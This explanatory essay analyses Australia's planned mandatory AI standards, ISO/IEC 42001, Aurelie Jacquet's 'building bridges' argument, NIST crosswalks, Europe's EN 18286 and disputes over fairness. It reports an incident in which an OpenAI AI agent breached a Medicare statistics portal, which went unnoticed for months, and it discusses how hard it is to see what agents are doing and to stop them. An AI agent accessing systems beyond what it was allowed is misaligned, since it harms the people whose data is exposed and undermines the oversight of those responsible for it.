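On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI" in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney. These will be mandatory rules set by legislation, which he hoped to bring to Parliament early in 2027. AS ISO/IEC 42001 is also an Australian Standard (the "AS" in its name), but it is a voluntary document that Standards Australia adopted from ISO and IEC.

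The July proposals also covered different subjects from 42001, mainly large data centres and the use of Australian creative work to train AI. Maddocks' *Commonwealth Government announces Australian Standards for AI* (2026) lists the expected duties of data centre operators, such as underwriting new power supply, paying for grid connections and putting at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. A company could meet every requirement of 42001 without doing any of these things.

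The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran a public consultation from 18 September to 9 October. Its consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), sought views on requirements for large data centres and conditions for AI training. The rules would apply to data centres of 30 megawatts or more, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026), and companies training advanced models in Australia would have to report certain incidents.

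IT-043 has no announced role in this work. Albanese put a new Office of AI in his own department in charge of coordinating the design, and did not mention Standards Australia or ISO. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*, the notice that opened the consultation, refers to work with state governments and "targeted stakeholder engagement". That engagement could include Standards Australia, but the notice does not name it. Still, Albanese's warning that "others will write the rules" if Australia hung back was similar to Standards Australia's 2019 argument for being a maker of standards.

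In November Albanese announced a safety regulator to enforce the new standards on companies with the most advanced AI models, which brought the plan closer to SC 42's subject matter. He was responding to a June breach of a Medicare statistics portal by an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI. The government had not learned of the breach until September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that these companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks and notify the government quickly of incidents.

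A company with a 42001 management system would have some of the necessary processes in place, and the legislation could refer to the standard for them. But the government also wants independent checks of the models themselves, which a 42001 certificate could not replace. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out these checks, and companies that refused them could face penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

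The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to specify what skills the people testing the models must have. SC 42 had faced a similar question about the auditors of AI management systems, which it addressed in ISO/IEC 42006.

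## Jacquet's account of how countries reach agreement, and the objections to it

Australia's planned AI rules will differ from Europe's, and a company that operates in both places will have to follow both. Jacquet expects such differences to last. She proposes that countries agree on standards an organisation can use under any of their laws, which she calls building bridges. She argues for this mostly by pointing to agreements countries have already reached, and has said much less about how they reached them.

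### From algorithmic trading to "building bridges"

Jacquet began a January 2021 interview on the podcast Data Futurology, *Standardisation and Governance of AI with Aurelie Jacquet* (Flores, 2021), by discussing her career. Her years in algorithmic trading explain much of her argument. According to Standards Australia's *Aurelie Jacquet*, a profile apparently written in 2022, she saw a regulatory backlash against algorithmic traders after the global financial crisis. She concluded that an industry should develop internationally recognised good practice early, to separate responsible firms from the rest and perhaps avoid a similar backlash.

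According to the profile, Jacquet was appointed chair of IT-043 in December 2018. The profile also gives her reasons for working through ISO: each country has one vote, and she believes the organization has an "incomparable track record" of reaching consensus on complex issues.

By 2024 the bridges were a theme of Jacquet's talks, and she used the phrase as a heading for slides on the EU's AI Act, an assurance framework from New South Wales and the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. She also said in her slides that standards offer a robust, repeatable process that other countries recognise, which lets an organisation expand its use of AI responsibly.

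She set out the argument most fully in 2026, on Technology and Security. It has four steps:

1. Countries will not all adopt the same AI law. Jacquet used to work in international arbitration, where the parties choose which law applies, and said she had never seen the whole world adopt one regulation.
2. Countries can still agree on the key controls an organisation should have.
3. An organisation with those controls can use much of the same work to satisfy different laws. Otherwise it faces separate sets of rules on security, data and AI in every country.
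4. Australia's rules and practices are tied to those of other countries through trade and technology, so it "cannot be a taker" and has to help shape the standards.

In an interview published in April 2026, Jacquet said standards are most useful when they define baseline controls, "the must do", without prescribing every step (Hamer, 2026, *The moment “responsible AI” becomes real*). This makes agreement easier, because countries only have to settle on a minimum.

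The fourth step has the same weakness as Standards Australia's 2019 argument for being a maker of standards. Australia needs suitable standards, but that doesn't show that taking part would change them. Jacquet gives no example in these interviews of a clause that Australians changed.

Her main example is Singapore's adoption of 42001 after Australia's, a case of two countries agreeing to use a finished text. She does not say which countries disagreed while SC 42 was drafting it, what they objected to or who gave way.

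Jacquet comes closest to describing a negotiation when she talks about groups that advise governments. She has worked with one for the European Commission, a federal group of 12 experts in Australia and a New South Wales committee that assesses AI projects. She said experts in the same room could "advocate in a friendly manner", understand where they differed and reach a conclusion much faster than if they had advised separately. She wants government, academia and industry represented because together they understand the problem better and can find solutions that work in practice.

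Jacquet's account plausibly explains how to get good advice, but an advisory group doesn't have to reconcile national positions or get a text through a ballot of 30 countries. Her list also leaves out consumer groups and the people an AI system affects, although IT-043 includes a consumer federation.

### Crosswalks with the American framework

A crosswalk is a table that matches parts of one document with related parts of another. A company that already follows the NIST framework can use one to see how much of its work also counts towards an ISO standard. NIST (2023) describes alignment with international standards as a top priority.

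NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks from its framework to several SC 42 standards, including 42001, 23894 and 42005, and to guidance from Singapore, South Korea and Japan. This is good evidence for Jacquet's view that countries can connect their approaches without having the same rules. The crosswalk for 42001 also shows how loose some of the connections are. These are four of its rows, as published by NIST:

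| The NIST framework asks an organisation to | Related parts of 42001 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system in use | Monitoring, system operation, event logs | Closely |
| Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Assessing effects on individuals, groups and society | Both call for an assessment, and neither says which measure of fairness to use |
| Let affected people report problems and appeal outcomes | Information for users, external reporting, communication of incidents | Reporting matches, but none of the headings mentions appeals |
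| Demonstrate that the system is safe and can fail safely | Risk assessment, testing, monitoring, event logs | Testing might demonstrate this, but having a test process does not |

In the loan example, a bank could satisfy the 42001 entries in the third row and still give a self-employed applicant no way to appeal a refusal.

NIST warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean either document fully covers the other. Outside organisations make many of the crosswalks. Microsoft supplied this one, working from the final draft of 42001. It contains small mistakes, such as calling the same control "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another.

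Deciding what counts as a match also takes some judgement. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), from the American standards body for information technology, lists no counterpart in the NIST framework for the ISO clause on communication and consultation. But the framework includes an item on collecting feedback from people outside the organisation, which Microsoft matched with several parts of 42001. INCITS compared the documents much more broadly, which probably explains the difference.

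A country can also use the bridge to bring its own ideas into the standards. NIST wants international standards to incorporate its framework, which would make the framework more useful to American companies abroad. Singapore, which has a much smaller population than Australia, has two crosswalks on the list that connect its AI testing framework to NIST's work. The list contains no Australian documents.

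### Why Europe wrote its own standard

Europe is a harder test, because its AI Act is binding. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show otherwise.

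The European Commission's *General FAQ* says Europe prefers international standards where they fit, and its standards bodies can adopt ISO texts in full. But the Commission asked for a new standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. It said the goals and definitions of 42001 were "not aligned" with the Act's requirements.

An organisation uses 42001 to manage AI in line with its own objectives and criteria for acceptable risk, whereas Article 17 is meant to ensure that providers of high-risk systems comply with a law protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. One gap is that the Act requires a strategy for legal compliance, including how the provider will have its systems assessed. BSI (2026), Britain's standards body, compared the two and found nothing in 42001 that supplies such a strategy.

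Suppose an Australian company sells its loan-scoring model to banks in Europe, where the Act treats most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Its 42001 certificate may reassure the banks, but it does not create a presumption that the company meets Article 17. To get that presumption, the company needs to follow the European standard, EN 18286. Otherwise, it can try to prove compliance some other way.

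The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the presumption took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything", since quality management is only one of ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards.

Companies with a 42001 system can build on it. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) says they can use a mapping between that system and the Act's obligations. Europe has also adopted 42001 as a European standard, though not as the one that satisfies Article 17. So the European case supports a limited version of Jacquet's argument. Shared controls can reduce the work of complying with a foreign law, but they can't replace requirements that the law adds.

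Jacquet has mixed views of the European approach. She said on Technology and Security that a law covering AI in every industry is difficult to implement where older laws already apply. But she liked that the approach combines broad legal principles with standards and guidance, because legislators find it hard to amend a law each time the technology changes.

### Companies and poorer countries

Each country has one vote, which prevents a large company from winning a ballot but not from sending experts to the working groups that draft the text. The same concern has come up in Europe, where the European Ombudsman asked the Commission how transparent and inclusive its process for AI standards is. Researchers at the JRC, the Commission's science service, point out that the Commission's request for standards explicitly requires measures to help smaller firms and groups representing society take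 part. Those measures could help, though a small charity would still need someone with time to attend.

Jacquet said on the podcast that she had worked with Amazon Web Services, a sponsor of the Sydney plenary, on guidance for building AI responsibly, and had also worked on a report about the Commonwealth Bank's use of AI. This experience helps her judge what a company can realistically do, but it also gives her a professional interest in standards that companies find workable. She has long seen good practice as a way to avoid heavier regulation.

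Poorer countries face a more basic problem. If they have no experts to send, their vote has little influence on the text. Standards Australia's profile mentions about 200 experts and 29 participating countries, a small minority of the world's countries. Europe funds its experts' participation, and the European Commission says its StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 of them, or roughly €7,800 each.

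Standards leaders recognise the problem. Digital Watch's *Harmonizing High-Tech* reports that the head of ISO, Sergio Mujica, called for active engagement with developing countries to give them a voice. Speakers in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* wanted more training and support for them. These aims do not show that participation has improved. India is a partial exception to the pattern, because its standards bureau connects its national work with SC 42. Other countries can adopt the finished standards without having helped to write them, but that is the position Jacquet wants Australia to avoid.

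### Slow drafting

*AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce, argues that standards need time so that many groups can be heard and reach consensus. The chamber represents businesses, which often prefer voluntary standards to legislation, but the point is reasonable, because a text that a few people wrote quickly would be easier for everyone else to reject.

Late standards can delay the laws that depend on them, as happened in Europe. The consultant Adam Leon Smith predicted that standards for the EU's AI Act were unlikely to be ready before 2026, because the committee was unusually large and diverse and the Act asked for things that no international standard covered. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744*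 (2026) lists late standards as one cause of a heavier compliance burden than expected. Jacquet values standards partly because they can adapt faster than laws, but in this case legislators had to change the law because the standards were late.

NIST is trying to shorten the process with "zero drafts". It collects comments on a subject and prepares a thorough draft before a standards organisation takes it up. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the first zero draft, which NIST released in July for comment until 16 September. A good draft could save a working group many months, although countries would still need time to comment and vote. It would also give whoever wrote it early influence over the text.

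### Can consensus settle what is fair?

More time would not resolve every disagreement. Suppose 1,000 employees and 1,000 self-employed people apply for loans, and 800 of the employees and 500 of the self-employed would repay. A perfectly accurate model would approve exactly those 1,300 people. It would refuse nobody who would have repaid, but it would approve 80% of the employees and 50% of the self-employed.

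The bank could make the approval rates equal by lending to 650 people in each group. It would then refuse 150 employees who would have repaid, and lend to 150 self-employed people who would not. Since the model in this example is already perfect, better technology can't remove the conflict.

General-purpose language models make the problem harder. The same model may help with loans, job applications and medical questions, so a tester has no single kind of decision to count.

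Jacquet proposes deciding what fairness means for each use. Hamer reports that teams were asking Jacquet how to "do fairness" in 2018, and that she worked through what it meant in their context. She thinks policies that nobody can apply to a specific use are worthless. An international standard can therefore require a fairness assessment without specifying how to measure fairness.

This is a sensible way to get countries to agree, because they can share a procedure even if they have different ideas of fairness. But it leaves the decision to the bank, which has money at stake, unless a law or regulator steps in. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* describes a discussion in which the question of "what is good enough" kept coming up. A participant could agree to every step of an assessment and still disagree about the answer to that question.

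*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act borrows its method from product safety law. That method works well for something like a ladder, where engineers can agree on how much weight it should hold, but it is less suited to deciding how a bank should treat two groups of applicants.

The EU intervened in its standards committee's work on such questions. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, found that it had done so in ways it admitted were exceptional, and had joined working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The Commission says its representatives attend these meetings to keep the standards in line with the Act but do not take part in the drafting. Even if that is right, they have more influence over the text than an ordinary observer would.

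### Frontier AI and everyday risk management

Jacquet sees another gap, between researchers who study the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models, and the people who manage risk inside organisations. She said on Technology and Security that the two groups would have to come closer together. She gave the example of child sexual abuse material. Researchers are looking for ways to limit such exploitation, and risk managers need to understand the results well enough to apply them when a new model arrives.

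Standards bodies and the developers of these models already have some contact. One of ISO/IEC JTC 1's AI workshops included an introduction to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the developers. In the Digital Watch discussion, OpenAI's head of AI standards spoke of translating the company's internal risk practices into a common language for customers.

Jacquet also said that she did not believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. She did not say whether she doubted the idea itself or only that anyone would build it. Her scepticism fits her broader view that each new kind of AI calls for small changes to existing practices. She told Hamer that AI amplifies existing risks and creates new sources of risk, but does not create new risks.

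AI advanced rapidly during the rest of 2026, particularly in mathematics and software, and agents took on longer tasks with less supervision. So it is risky to assume that small changes will be enough, especially when a standard can take three years to write. Organisations need to prepare for much more capable systems, whether or not they call them AGI.

The breach of the Medicare statistics portal by an OpenAI agent in June did not require AGI either. It supports Jacquet's warnings that people often cannot see what agents are doing and need a way to stop them. But it shows a limit of the controls she wants countries to share. Under the incident control in 42001, an organisation plans how it will tell users of its AI about an incident, and the Australian government was not a user of this agent. Another control covers information for other interested parties, but the organisation works out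 for itself what it has to report. Albanese's proposed legal duty to notify quickly would deal more directly with the government's late discovery of the breach.
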